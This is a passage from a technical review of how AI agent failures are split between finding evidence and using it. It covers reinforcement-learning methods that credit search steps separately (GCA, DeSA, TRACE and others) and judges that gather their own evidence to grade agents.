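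Medicine offers a natural version of this comparison, because a doctor can read a complete case description or question the patient. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called CRAFT-MD that makes this comparison. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers design a more realistic test to evaluate AI’s clinical communication skills* reports that the test uses 2,000 case descriptions, with one AI agent playing the patient and another grading the diagnosis, and that human experts then review the encounters. It also reports that all four models tested did well on exam-style questions and worse in conversation. Poor questioning could explain the difference, but so could the scattering of facts over many turns. The experts therefore assessed separately how well the models gathered information and how accurate they were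 when the information was scattered.

Supplying the evidence and imagining an ideal user can give quite different diagnoses. Take a weaker refund agent that opens the ledger half the time, reads it correctly half the time, and is right 20% of the time without it. It fails on 65 of 100 complaints:

| Change | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| The agent always gets the ledger but reads as before | 15 |
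| The agent reads perfectly but searches as before | 25 |
| Both | 65 |

Twenty-five failures need both repairs. The exploration gap includes them, so using it to measure search failures gives a total of 40, although handing over the ledger alone would repair only 15.

### Sorting failures by what the agent saw

Rerunning tasks is expensive and sometimes impossible, so in most studies, researchers read the trajectories they already have. They check whether the decisive evidence ever reached the agent and, if it did, what the agent did with it.

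Liu and colleagues label each unmet requirement of a failed RoboQuest task by the earliest breakdown that the agent never repaired. If the robot never finds one object and drops another on the way to the tray, half of that failure counts as missing evidence and half as faulty execution. Across the three strongest models, missing evidence accounted for 43% to 46% of failures, wrong decisions for 23% to 31%, and faulty execution for 18% to 21%. The rest were side effects, such as spilling the contents of a mug while reading the label underneath. A controlled comparison supports the labels. Success fell by 8 to 10 points when objects started out of view or under a cover, and all the additional failures were cases of missing evidence.

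In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that look for the causes of faults in large computer systems. For each trajectory, they checked whether the agent came across the faulty component, queried it, identified it as a cause and named it in the final answer. Often the supporting evidence existed but the agent never fetched it. The agent seldom fetched evidence and then ignored it, and the researchers concluded that the bottleneck is discovery rather than reasoning.

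Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They reordered the investigation to put the paths from symptom to cause first, without adding any information. The share of incidents that the models diagnosed correctly in most of their runs rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model. The original failures were therefore due at least partly to how the models used the evidence. The models tended to keep early wrong beliefs even when later evidence contradicted them.

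### Comparing runs that pass through the same state

If one run of a task succeeds and another fails, the point where they diverge may reveal the mistake. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites for finding such points. Software behind each site records every page the agent reaches and every fact the site has shown it. In the 1,800 tasks, the agent has to do things like add a bag with certain features to a shopping cart. Many tasks include near-identical items whose differences from the right one appear only on their detail pages.

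The researchers measure exploration success, which requires the right item to be the last one the agent opens before its final action, and execution success among the runs that pass this test. Three small agents with similar overall results had somewhat different profiles:

| Agent | Overall success | Exploration | Execution after successful exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% |
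| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives almost exactly the overall success rate, so lucky successes are rare on these sites. But the exploration column also partly measures reasoning. If an agent opens the right item, fails to recognise it and moves on to another, its run counts as an exploration failure even though it has seen the decisive evidence.

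Chung and colleagues locate the mistake by comparing a failed run with a successful one at the last state they share. If the two runs then take different actions and neither finishes, the failed run took a wrong branch. If only the successful run finishes there, the failed run delayed its commitment, and if only the failed run finishes, it committed prematurely. For example, two refund agents might both read the chat and the order page. If the successful agent then opens the ledger and the failed one answers "paid", the failed agent committed prematurely. On the ten websites, wrong branches most often began with opening the wrong item's page. Agents that committed prematurely had mostly skipped looking at item pages or moving to other parts of the site.

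This method needs a successful run of the same task and an environment that records its state completely. It also assumes that the divergence decided the result. A single pair of runs can't show this, because the failed run might still have recovered. Running the agent several times from the shared state, as Math-Shepherd does to label steps in mathematics, would show how much the choice reduced the chance of success. The recorded state also leaves out what the agent inferred. Two agents that have seen the same pages may already have drawn different conclusions from them, in which case the error came before the visible split.

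When no agent succeeds, a simple search program can provide the comparison. *Failing to Explore* scores the best value found within a fixed number of queries as a share of the maximum. With 36 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.85 on a hidden landscape, 0.58 on a tree of hidden rewards and 0.68 on a logic puzzle. Programs of a few lines scored 0.94, 0.94 and 0.77. The landscape program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and spends the rest near the best point so far. The budget was therefore large enough to find good solutions, although the same people designed the programs and the traps in the tasks, so the programs may suit these tasks unusually well.

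Dividing the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the models' scores, a result that doesn't depend on those programs. The researchers proved that dividing queries this way can't help an optimal searcher on these tasks, so the models must have wasted queries in their single runs.

### Why the shares differ so much

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, sorted the failures of web research agents using 300 problems from each of several benchmarks. Poor exploration caused about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, and about 6% on GAIA. Together with the other studies, this gives a wide range:

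| Study | Tasks | Failures attributed to search | Where the label goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | BrowseComp | About 78% | Earliest stage at which the error is unrecoverable |
| Liu and colleagues | RoboQuest | 43% to 46% | Earliest unrepaired breakdown, for each unmet requirement |
| Song and colleagues | Five kinds of tool use | 27% to 30% | First unsuccessful subtask |
| Zhou and colleagues | GAIA | About 6% | Earliest stage at which the error is unrecoverable |

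The first and last rows use the same rule, so the difference between them must come largely from the tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran five independent attempts at each question and compared the search queries using Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. On BrowseComp, the similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round of searching to 0.16 in the third, while on GAIA it was still above 0.54. BrowseComp questions apparently leave many plausible directions open, and an agent can easily use up its whole budget on a wrong one. On GAIA, the next search is more often obvious, so failures come later, when the agent combines its findings.

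An average can hide equally large differences within one study. Song and colleagues analysed 142 failed runs by three models. Of GPT-4.1's 53 failures, 16 (30%) were exploration failures, and 10 of those came from a single environment, a medical records system. Its search tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and agents often didn't realise there was more. Without that system, the share of exploration failures falls to 14%. The retail tasks had no exploration failures.

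These figures are also shares of failures, so they depend on how well the agent does everything else. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks because of its search and 60 because of its reasoning, so search accounts for 25% of its failures. If a better model cuts the reasoning failures to 5, search's share rises to 80%, even though the agent's search hasn't changed.

The labelling rule also affects the diagnosis. Blaming the earliest unrecoverable stage avoids counting one error again with every later mistake it caused, but it favours search as the explanation because search usually comes before the use of its results. For the weaker refund agent, the rule would attribute 40 of 65 failures (62%) to search, while supplying the ledger would repair only 23% of the failures. In the other search failures, the agent would have misread the ledger if it had found it, but the trajectory doesn't show that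 error because the agent never got that far.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a search error. In RoboQuest, the hiding places that agents never opened had typically appeared in their camera images five or more times. The label is "missing evidence", but "a bad decision not to look" would fit just as well. By contrast, in *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) count failures to check as misuse of available information, a category that covers 57.9% of the decisive errors in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. This includes false premises, where an agent acts on an assumption it never checked, which make up 30.7% of all decisive errors. In one run, a command to enter a project folder silently failed, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. If false premises counted as missing evidence instead, the share for misused information would drop to 27.2%.

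Even the earliest point of failure is hard to identify. Zhao and colleagues found that in half the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the runs became unrecoverable only around step 12 and showed a visible sign of trouble around step 16. Starting from the visible sign may therefore lead to a different cause than starting from the decisive error. "Unrecoverable" means only that the agent didn't recover in that run. The agent overcame at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so finding a mistake in a failed run is not enough to explain the failure.

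### Testing a diagnosis with a repair

If a diagnosis is right, repairing the supposed fault should prevent the failures attributed to it. Song and colleagues changed the medical records tool so that it showed how many records existed and how many it had returned. GPT-4.1's ten navigation failures disappeared, which confirmed the diagnosis. However, its total failures on those tasks fell only from 11 to 5, because some runs that now found all the records exhausted their budget, a problem the missing records had hidden.

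Jha and colleagues had a fixed program manage the search instead of the model. The program tracked which components still needed checking and fetched the evidence for one at a time. The model judged that evidence and could suggest further components to check. Averaged over 35 incidents, the share of faulty components that GPT-5.1 identified in at least two of its three runs rose from 11.4% to 82.9%. This strongly supports their view that the failures came from the search, although the program also gave the model short, focused pieces of evidence, which probably made the reasoning easier.

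Zhou and colleagues' test of a fix is less conclusive. Their method lists up to five hypotheses and investigates each one separately before comparing the evidence. On a small subset of BrowseComp, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running the ordinary agent five times and keeping its most confident answer reached 58.3%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 60 questions, in which case the two methods differed by one question. Trying more directions clearly helped, but it is harder to tell from these results whether the agent's early commitment to one direction was the main fault.

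## Can finding evidence and using it be rewarded separately?

Training on final answers can make a search agent more accurate while fewer of its answers rest on anything it found. Liu and colleagues describe this in *Grounded Credit Assignment*. They used Search-R1, a recipe from 2025 in which a language model searches Wikipedia over several turns and earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the recipe raised accuracy on all seven sets of test questions, from an average of 14.0% to 37.4%. The researchers also counted how many of the right answers had support, meaning that the answer appeared somewhere in the text the agent had retrieved. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that need more than one fact, this share fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. With a slightly more lenient test of correctness, the percentages correspond to these counts:

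| Bamboogle | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25 | 35 |
| Right answers with evidence | 21 | 15 |
| Right answers without evidence | 4 | 20 |

The agent answered ten more questions correctly, but six fewer with evidence. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, the supported share fell from 88.3% to 71.8%. But the share rose on the other five sets, and the average rose from 75.0% to 76.9%, so outcome rewards don't always lower it.

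Answering from memory does little harm on questions about public facts, but no agent can remember whether a particular customer's bank rejected a transfer last week. An agent that habitually answers without looking would therefore fail in the refund task. If a program can detect a successful search, training can reward the search even when the answer is wrong. Several methods now do this, and they differ in how they define success and which tokens get the credit.

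### How an outcome reward treats a successful search

Liu and colleagues sort rollouts by whether any search returned text containing the right answer and whether the final answer was right:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | Supported success | Evidence wasted, because the agent misused it or ran out of turns |
| Evidence not found | Unsupported success | Failed search |

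They then worked out how much credit GRPO gives to the rollouts that found the evidence. Take a group of $n$ rollouts of the same question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As in the refund formula, let $h$ be the share that found the evidence, $u$ the share of those that answered correctly, and $g$ the share of the others that did. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the total advantage of the finders is

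$$\sum_{\text{finders}} A_i = \frac{n\,h\,(1-h)}{\sigma}\,(u-g).$$

The group's average reward is $hu+(1-h)g$, so the finders' average reward, $u$, exceeds it by $(1-h)(u-g)$. GRPO divides this difference by $\sigma$, so the $nh$ finders get a total advantage of $nh(1-h)(u-g)/\sigma$. The other rollouts get the same total with the opposite sign.

Since the first factor is never negative, the sign depends entirely on $u-g$, the grounding gap. Suppose three of five rollouts find the evidence but only one of them answers correctly, while one of the other two guesses the answer:

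| Rollout | Evidence | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found | Right | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Found | Wrong | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Found | Wrong | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Not found | Right | 1 | +1.22 |
| 5 | Not found | Wrong | 0 | −0.82 |

Here $h$ is 0.6, $u$ is 1/3, $g$ is 1/2 and $\sigma$ is 0.49, so the finders' total is about −0.41. On balance, the update penalizes the rollouts whose searches worked. If rollout 2 had also answered correctly, the total would have been +0.41 with the same searches.

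The identity describes the sum of the advantages, but the actual update also depends on each rollout's length and how strongly the model's parameters respond to each token. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted tokens at four stages of a Search-R1 run. Of the tokens in searches up to the point where the answer first appeared, 38% to 51% belonged to rollouts that ended with a wrong answer. In rollouts that ended with a right answer, 33% to 40% of the tokens belonged to searches made after the answer had appeared, or to rollouts that never found it.

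These figures show that an outcome reward misplaces a good deal of credit, but they don't prove that this caused the decline on Bamboogle. Unsupported successes made up only 2% to 3% of all rollouts in the researchers' training logs, which suggests that the gap was positive in most groups. Wasted evidence probably weakened the credit for searching more than lucky guesses did.

### A correction of at most 10%

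Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA) leaves the reward as it is and adjusts the advantage of individual tokens. It divides a rollout into the searches up to the first one that returned the answer, all other searches, and the final answer. If $A$ is the rollout's ordinary advantage, a token receives

$$A + 0.2\,|A|\,w\,c.$$

The weight $w$ lies between −1 and +1 and depends on the type of rollout and the token's part of it. The factor $c$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and concentrates the correction on the tokens that seem to matter most. It is larger for tokens the model was unsure about, such as a key word in a query, when $w$ is positive, and for tokens the model was confident about, such as a wrong year, when $w$ is negative. With these ranges, the correction never exceeds 10% of $A$, so a token's advantage can't change sign.

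In the group of five, the largest possible corrections give these advantages:

| Rollout | Before correction | Searches up to the first find | Other searches | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found, right answer | +1.22 | +1.29 | +1.21 | +1.35 |
| Evidence found, wrong answer (two rollouts) | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.83 | −0.90 |
| Evidence not found, right answer | +1.22 | none | +1.20 | +1.21 |
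| Evidence not found, wrong answer | −0.82 | none | −0.82 | −0.82 |

When an agent finds the evidence but misuses it, the method now penalizes the answer more than the search. It still rewards a correct answer that lacks supporting evidence, but slightly less. Before reducing that reward, the method runs queries built from the known answer to check whether the collection contains it. If it doesn't, the agent had to rely on memory, so the method excludes that rollout from the update.

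A correction this small can matter because it never lowers the credit for a successful search. The ordinary advantages of the three finders largely cancel, leaving −0.41. The corrections to their successful searches are all positive and add up to as much as 0.14, bringing the total for those searches to about −0.27. The searches still lose credit in this group, but only about two thirds as much. In a group where the finders do no better than the others, only the correction favours their searches overall.

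The results were better than the size of the correction might suggest:

| | 3B model, Search-R1 | 3B model, GCA | 30B model, Search-R1 | 30B model, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.4% | 43.1% | 46.3% | 52.6% |
| Evidence found | 45.8% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| Right answers when evidence was found | 66.0% | 66.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
| Right answers backed by evidence | 76.9% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 94.1% |

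On Bamboogle, the supported share for the small model rose from 42.9% to 96.0%. That model improved almost entirely by finding evidence more often. But the newly found evidence may have been for harder questions, so the steady 66% doesn't prove that the model's use of evidence stayed the same. The larger model improved at both finding and using evidence.

Merging useful and redundant searches into one category lowered the small model's accuracy to 40.3% and its supported share to 82.0%. The size of the correction also matters. Raising all the weights so that the limit became 15% cut the small model's accuracy to 36.9%, slightly below that of Search-R1. A run with a far larger correction and no cap on $c$ degenerated within 145 steps. The larger model was more sensitive. Reducing all the weights by a quarter lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 48.0%, and raising them by a quarter lowered it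 to 46.8%, almost erasing the gain. A developer would therefore probably have to tune the method for a new task.

GiGPO also came close, though it doesn't separate searching from answering. It compares actions taken from the same state, and it averaged 42.1% on the small model. On Bamboogle it scored 64.1%, compared with 39.2% for GCA. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from assigning credit more finely in general.

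### Training the search first

Another option is to teach the two skills one after the other. DREAM let an agent practise using information before it could find any, while *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) teaches the agent to search first. In the first stage of its method, DeSA, the agent earns 1 if the right answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved and 0 otherwise, whatever it answers, so good searches are rewarded even if the agent can't yet use the results. In the second stage, the reward depends only on the final answer.

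Wang and colleagues also tracked faulty searching, which included not searching at all, repeating an identical query and sending a malformed one. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter model, pooled over seven sets of questions:

| | Evidence found | Right answers | Rollouts with faulty searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 59.5% | 36.0% | 23.4% |
| DeSA after the first stage | 62.6% | 29.2% | 14.6% |
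| DeSA after the second stage | 64.5% | 40.3% | 7.0% |

The searches kept improving in the second stage, when nothing rewarded them directly. The refund formula predicts this, because finding evidence leads to more reward once the agent can use it.

The first stage, which rewards only the searches, must end before the agent's answers get worse. After about 50 training steps, accuracy dropped abruptly even though the agent kept finding more evidence, because it got no reward for good answers. When the second stage began from step 100 or 200, the agent took much longer to recover and training was less stable. Developers using this method need to monitor accuracy during the first stage.

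Rewarding both skills at once, with half the reward for each, gave an average accuracy of 35.0% across the seven sets, compared with 36.3% for DeSA. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing the rewards confuses the agent, but a 1.3-point difference is weak support for that, especially since results for the baseline, Search-R1, vary by more. They used a published Search-R1 score of 33.6%, while Liu and colleagues ran Search-R1 on the same model and got 37.4%, higher than DeSA's score.

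### Crediting the search that found the evidence

DeSA gives one search reward to the whole rollout, so a useless query gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether crediting the right query helps. They built 14,000 training questions by linking facts from a database, so they knew which passages supported each part of the answer. One example asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. An agent needs to identify the monarch (Naratheinkha), his father (Narathu) and the father's dynasty (Pagan).

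The main measure, *coverage*, is the share of these parts for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages. If it has passages about the monarch's reign and the father's dynasty but none connecting the two men, its coverage is 2/3. A search earns credit for any increase in coverage over the rollout's previous best, so retrieving the same passage again earns nothing.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same questions. The scores below are averages over about 3,200 test questions. F1 here measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the right answer.

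| Reward | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Final answer, plus a coverage bonus for the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Final answer, plus coverage credit for the query that earned it | 54.34 |
| The same credit, shuffled between rollouts | 52.22 |

In the last version, the researchers swapped the credits among rollouts of the same question at the same point in the search. Queries received the same amounts of credit overall, but a query was often credited for another query's success. This removed about two thirds of the gain. This comparison is much better evidence that credit has to go to the right step than the experiments with mixed rewards for data analysis agents, which could not show whether it does.

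The method compares the searches that different rollouts make at the same point and standardises the results to set each query's credit, much as GRPO does with rewards. Queries that do worse than their group's average lose credit. If all five rollouts in a group make a second search and only one finds anything new, the tokens of the successful query gain at least 0.89. That gain can outweigh the penalty for a wrong answer, whereas GCA's correction never can.

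Huang and colleagues found that search credit helped mostly in groups whose rollouts received different outcome rewards, even though GRPO can already learn from those groups without it. Limiting the credit to tied groups, where every rollout gets the same outcome reward and GRPO would otherwise learn nothing, lowered performance by 2.27 points. Excluding tied groups lowered it by only 0.32. Both restrictions also reduced the total amount of credit, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of group type.

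A stricter measure withholds credit for a fact until the agent has found the facts that lead to it. In the Burma example, the passage about the father's dynasty would earn nothing until the agent found the link between father and son. When credit went to individual queries, this rule reduced the average F1 to 52.96. An agent may find facts in an unexpected order, and it apparently learns more if each search is credited immediately for the facts it finds.

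To see which skill had improved, the researchers ran the outcome-trained agent and the agent with query credit on 1,200 further questions with known supporting passages. With query credit, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, and the number of questions with full coverage rose from 142 to 167, still only 14% of the total. Searches per question rose only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.55. Query credit taught the agent to find more evidence, but there was little sign that it used the evidence better, since it was not consistently better at answering when both agents had found the same share.

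### Paying for a more probable answer

A useful search should make the right answer easier to predict, so a method can also measure how much each turn changes its probability. A language model, which we can call the reader, takes in everything the agent has collected so far. The training program then looks up the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, defines the *information gain* of turn $t$ as

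$$r_t = \log p(y^* \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_t) - \log p(y^* \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $y^*$ the right answer and $e_1, \dots, e_t$ the evidence from the first $t$ turns. If a record raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.6, the gain is $\ln(0.6/0.05) = \ln 12 \approx 2.48$. The sum of the gains over a rollout depends only on the first and last probabilities, so useless extra searches don't increase it.

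This has the same form as DREAM's exploration reward. The versions for language models differ mainly in which model is the reader. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO) uses the agent's own model. According to *A$^2$TGPO* (2026), a later method that builds on IGPO, the calculation takes one extra pass over the right answer per turn. CIGPO and a related method, TRACE, use a frozen copy of the model from before training.

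The choice of reader affects how well the reward separates finding evidence from using it. If the agent's own model is the reader, the reward for a good search still depends on how well the agent reads, but the reader improves as the agent does. A frozen reader gives the same reward for the same evidence throughout training, but it never gets better at reading.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, object to the plain difference in logarithms because it gives little credit for the last part of the work. They first calculate how far the reader is from certainty:

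$$d = -\bar{\ell} + 0.1,$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the right answer. A turn's credit is $\ln(d_{\text{before}}/d_{\text{after}})$, so it depends on how much of the remaining distance the turn closes. For an answer of one token, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Change in the probability of the right answer | Difference in logarithms | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
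| 0.05 to 0.6 | +2.48 | +1.62 |
| 0.6 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | +0.41 | +1.09 |

Under TRACE, the final improvement earns about two thirds as much as the first, instead of a sixth as much. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 30.0% with outcome rewards, 32.4% with the plain difference added and 35.5% with the TRACE formula.

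Search results often contain only a list of links, and the probability rises only when the agent opens the right one. TRACE therefore averages each turn's gain with those of the next two turns, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. If the three gains are 0 for a search, 1.62 for opening a page and 0 for the turn after that, the search is credited with $0.8 \times 1.62 / 2.44 \approx 0.53$. Looking much further ahead reduced accuracy to 28.9%, probably because searches then got credit for later turns that had little to do with them.

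Across four benchmarks, TRACE raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's average score from 29.5% with outcome-only GRPO to 34.0%, and the 30-billion-parameter agent's from 32.5% to 38.1%. The agents could take up to 60 turns with tools, so these tests are closer to real investigations than most of the others. Each ablation was a single training run, so the exact ranking of the formulas is less certain than the overall improvement.

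The evidence from CIGPO is harder to interpret. Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose documents from a small collection. With outcome rewards alone, its F1 rose to 0.430 and then collapsed to zero because every output broke the required format. All the rollouts received the same penalty, so their advantages were zero and the model couldn't recover. With information gain, F1 reached 0.518. But each group contained only two rollouts, so tied rewards were especially likely, and Dou suggests that any reward that varies between turns might have prevented the collapse. The share of exactly right answers also fell from 24.2% to 15.0% in the second half of training, while F1 rose.

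### Verdicts that appear in no record

All these methods use the right answer, or annotations built around it, to recognise a useful search. The trained agent doesn't need them, but somebody has to supply them for training. A shop could use old complaints whose outcome it has since confirmed, but no such answers exist for questions that nobody has settled. Measuring coverage also requires a record of which passages matter. Huang and colleagues got this record easily because they generated the questions from known facts. For real complaints, somebody would have to note which document settled each case.

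Looking for the answer's text in the search results takes fewer resources and can work well. When Huang and colleagues gave query credit for this text match instead of coverage, the average F1 was 53.51, so the match kept nearly three quarters of the gain. But it can miss real evidence or credit an irrelevant passage. Liu and colleagues checked the passages that annotators had marked as evidence for 90,447 training questions. The answer's text was missing for 3.6% of the questions, but for only 0.04% after they excluded yes-or-no questions. The match therefore rarely misses evidence for ordinary answers, but these figures don't show how often the text appears in an irrelevant passage. That is a particular risk with short answers, and about 16% of the training questions had an accepted answer of four characters or fewer.

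Verdicts are much more like yes-or-no answers. In the refund task, none of the three records contains the words "not paid", so the agent has to infer that verdict from a reversal in the ledger. GCA would therefore treat every correct verdict as unsupported. Its check of the collection would also find nothing, so it would leave all the correct rollouts out of the update and the agent would learn only from its failures. Judges of computer-use agents have the same problem if their verdict is just "success" or "failure". Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the text match with a model that decides whether a passage supports the answer, or with a test that a program can run, but they haven't tried either.

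Information gain doesn't need the words to match, since a ledger can make "not paid" more probable without containing the phrase. It has other weaknesses:

- **Two possible verdicts leave little to gain.** If the reader starts at 0.5, even complete certainty is worth only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.
- **A reader may already know the answer.** If evidence raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, the plain formula gives a reward of only 0.05. Information gain may therefore do little to stop an agent from answering from memory.
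- **A reader can misjudge the evidence.** It may miss what a record implies, or become more confident because a passage merely mentions the right answer.

Tao and colleagues tested the choice of reader by replacing the frozen initial model with a version from step 200 of training. The agent scored 36.1% instead of 35.6%, so a slightly better reader made little difference. But both readers came from the same model and would probably share its larger blind spots. Tao and colleagues also limit their claims to short answers. A long report or a piece of software can be right in many forms, so the probability of one reference version may be a poor measure of progress.

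*InfoPO* credits a turn when the response measurably changes what the agent does next, without referring to the right answer. This suits tasks where the agent has to question a user about a vague request. The change shows that the information had an effect, but the effect may be harmful. An order page marked "refunded" would also change what the refund agent does next, by leading it to stop searching.

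### Why penalties for bad searches can backfire

Instead of rewarding useful searches, developers could penalise bad ones, which they can detect without knowing the answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *KnowCoder-A1* with an agent that answers questions by writing queries to a structured database of facts. They trained the agent with outcome rewards in two phases. In a separate experiment, they subtracted 0.2 each time the agent used a category or relation that it hadn't seen in any earlier result, or sent a query that ran for 300 seconds without finishing, up to a total of 0.5. F1 scores, which compare the agent's set of answers with the correct set, were lower with the penalties on all three sets of test questions.

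| Penalties | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| In the second phase only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| In both phases | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |

Chen and colleagues think the penalties discouraged trial and error. Suppose an agent guesses the name of a relation wrongly twice, learns from the error messages, and then finds all the right answers. The penalties reduce its reward from 1 to 0.6. In the second phase, an agent that makes no bad guesses but gets its answers only half right (an F1 of 0.5) also earns 0.6, including a small reward for correct formatting, so training does not favor the first rollout over the second. The penalties may also have been unnecessary, because invalid calls became less frequent under the outcome reward alone.

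However, Chen and colleagues supervised the main agent on more than outcomes. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on example trajectories, keeping only those in which every answer also appeared in something the agent had retrieved. The result therefore counts against punishing actions that look bad, but not against checking whether an agent found its evidence.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar result with DeSA. A 0.2 penalty on rollouts with repeated or invalid queries made the agent's behaviour more orderly, but average accuracy fell from 36.3% to 34.7%. The penalty seemed to stop the agent from finding as much evidence as it could. GCA also discourages redundant searches, but its correction is much gentler, at most 2% of the rollout's advantage.

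## How are judges that gather their own evidence trained and tested?

If the refund agent never opened the ledger, a judge with access to the shop's systems can open it instead of relying on the agent's record. But the judge's verdict then depends on what it opens and when it stops looking, so it has the same search problem as the agent it grades.

You et al. define an Agent-as-a-Judge as a system that runs explicit checks and uses their results in its verdict. At least one check must obtain evidence, verify a specific point, or reconsider a judgment based on another check's findings. Asking five models for an overall score and taking a vote doesn't qualify, even if each model plays a different role. A fixed test procedure can qualify, and so can a panel of judges who read only the record but revise their views after seeing one another's reasons. The definition therefore covers more than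 the judges discussed here, which look for evidence outside the record.

### What is access to the evidence worth?

The most direct test has the same model judge the same trajectories with and without tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, did this with 516 trajectories from 155 tasks in web research, file and database management, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect the state the agent had left behind. These are the judges' F1 scores overall and on two kinds of task:

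| Judge | Overall | Databases | Slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 59.0 | 65.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 72.4 | 67.3 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | 64.5 | 66.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools | 77.3 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 75.1 | 73.2 | 76.1 |

Access to tools raised both models' scores by about 13 points. The gains were large on slide tasks and small on database tasks, perhaps because a database agent's record already contains most of the relevant query results, while a list of clicks reveals little about the finished slide. A stronger model can partly compensate for not having access, since Gemini 3 Pro without tools beat GPT-5 mini with them. Allowing more turns with the tools also helped, especially when the limit was low. More reasoning effort helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8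 at high.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared judges that see different kinds of evidence. Their own judge, Gandalf, decides which files to open and which code to run for each criterion. It works on a temporary copy of the files and can't alter the agent's work, so its checks don't change what it grades. They tested it on 2,464 criteria for investment-banking documents and 396 criteria for personal tasks such as sending messages and booking appointments. The table gives the share of criteria each judge got wrong:

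| Judge | Evidence it uses | Banking documents | Personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools it chooses to consult | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Contents extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The agent's full log | 11.1% | 7.6% |

Extracted file contents were nearly enough for judging the banking documents but not the personal tasks, where a criterion may depend on whether a message was sent. The log usually records whether it was, so AutoRubric came close to Gandalf on those tasks at less than a fifth of the cost. The judges also differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the value of access alone, but they suggest that a developer should first check what the existing record omits.

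### Deciding what to check and when to stop

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach judges when to use tools, and You and colleagues give TIR-Judge and ARM-Thinker as examples. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to judges of computer-use agents, which work through an ordinary screen, mouse and keyboard. The paper calls the agent under evaluation the Actor. The researchers train the Judge, which writes the checks and gives the verdict, but keep the Probe frozen. The Probe is a separate model that operates the computer to carry out the checks.

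Grading proceeds as follows:

1. The Judge reads the task, the Actor's list of actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is "success". If any check is violated, it is "failure". Either verdict ends the process.
3. Otherwise the verdict is "uncertain", and the Probe receives the unresolved checks. It has up to 15 steps in the live application to find evidence, with instructions not to finish or repair the Actor's work.
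4. The Probe returns updated marks and supporting screenshots. The Judge revises its own marks and returns to the second step. The Probe can run at most twice.

The decisions about what to check and when to stop depend on each other. In the paper's example, the Actor had to add speaker notes to every slide. With GPT-5.4 as the Judge, the Probe was asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and kept scrolling without establishing whether every slide had notes. The trained Judge instead asked the Probe to look for a slide without notes. One such slide proves failure, so the Judge could stop as soon as the Probe found it.

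The wording of a check also affects whether the Probe can verify it. In another task, the Actor had to disable a feature called Presenter Console. The Probe verified this in two steps when the check named the menu that contains the setting, but when the check named only the feature, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

### Why is the Probe frozen?

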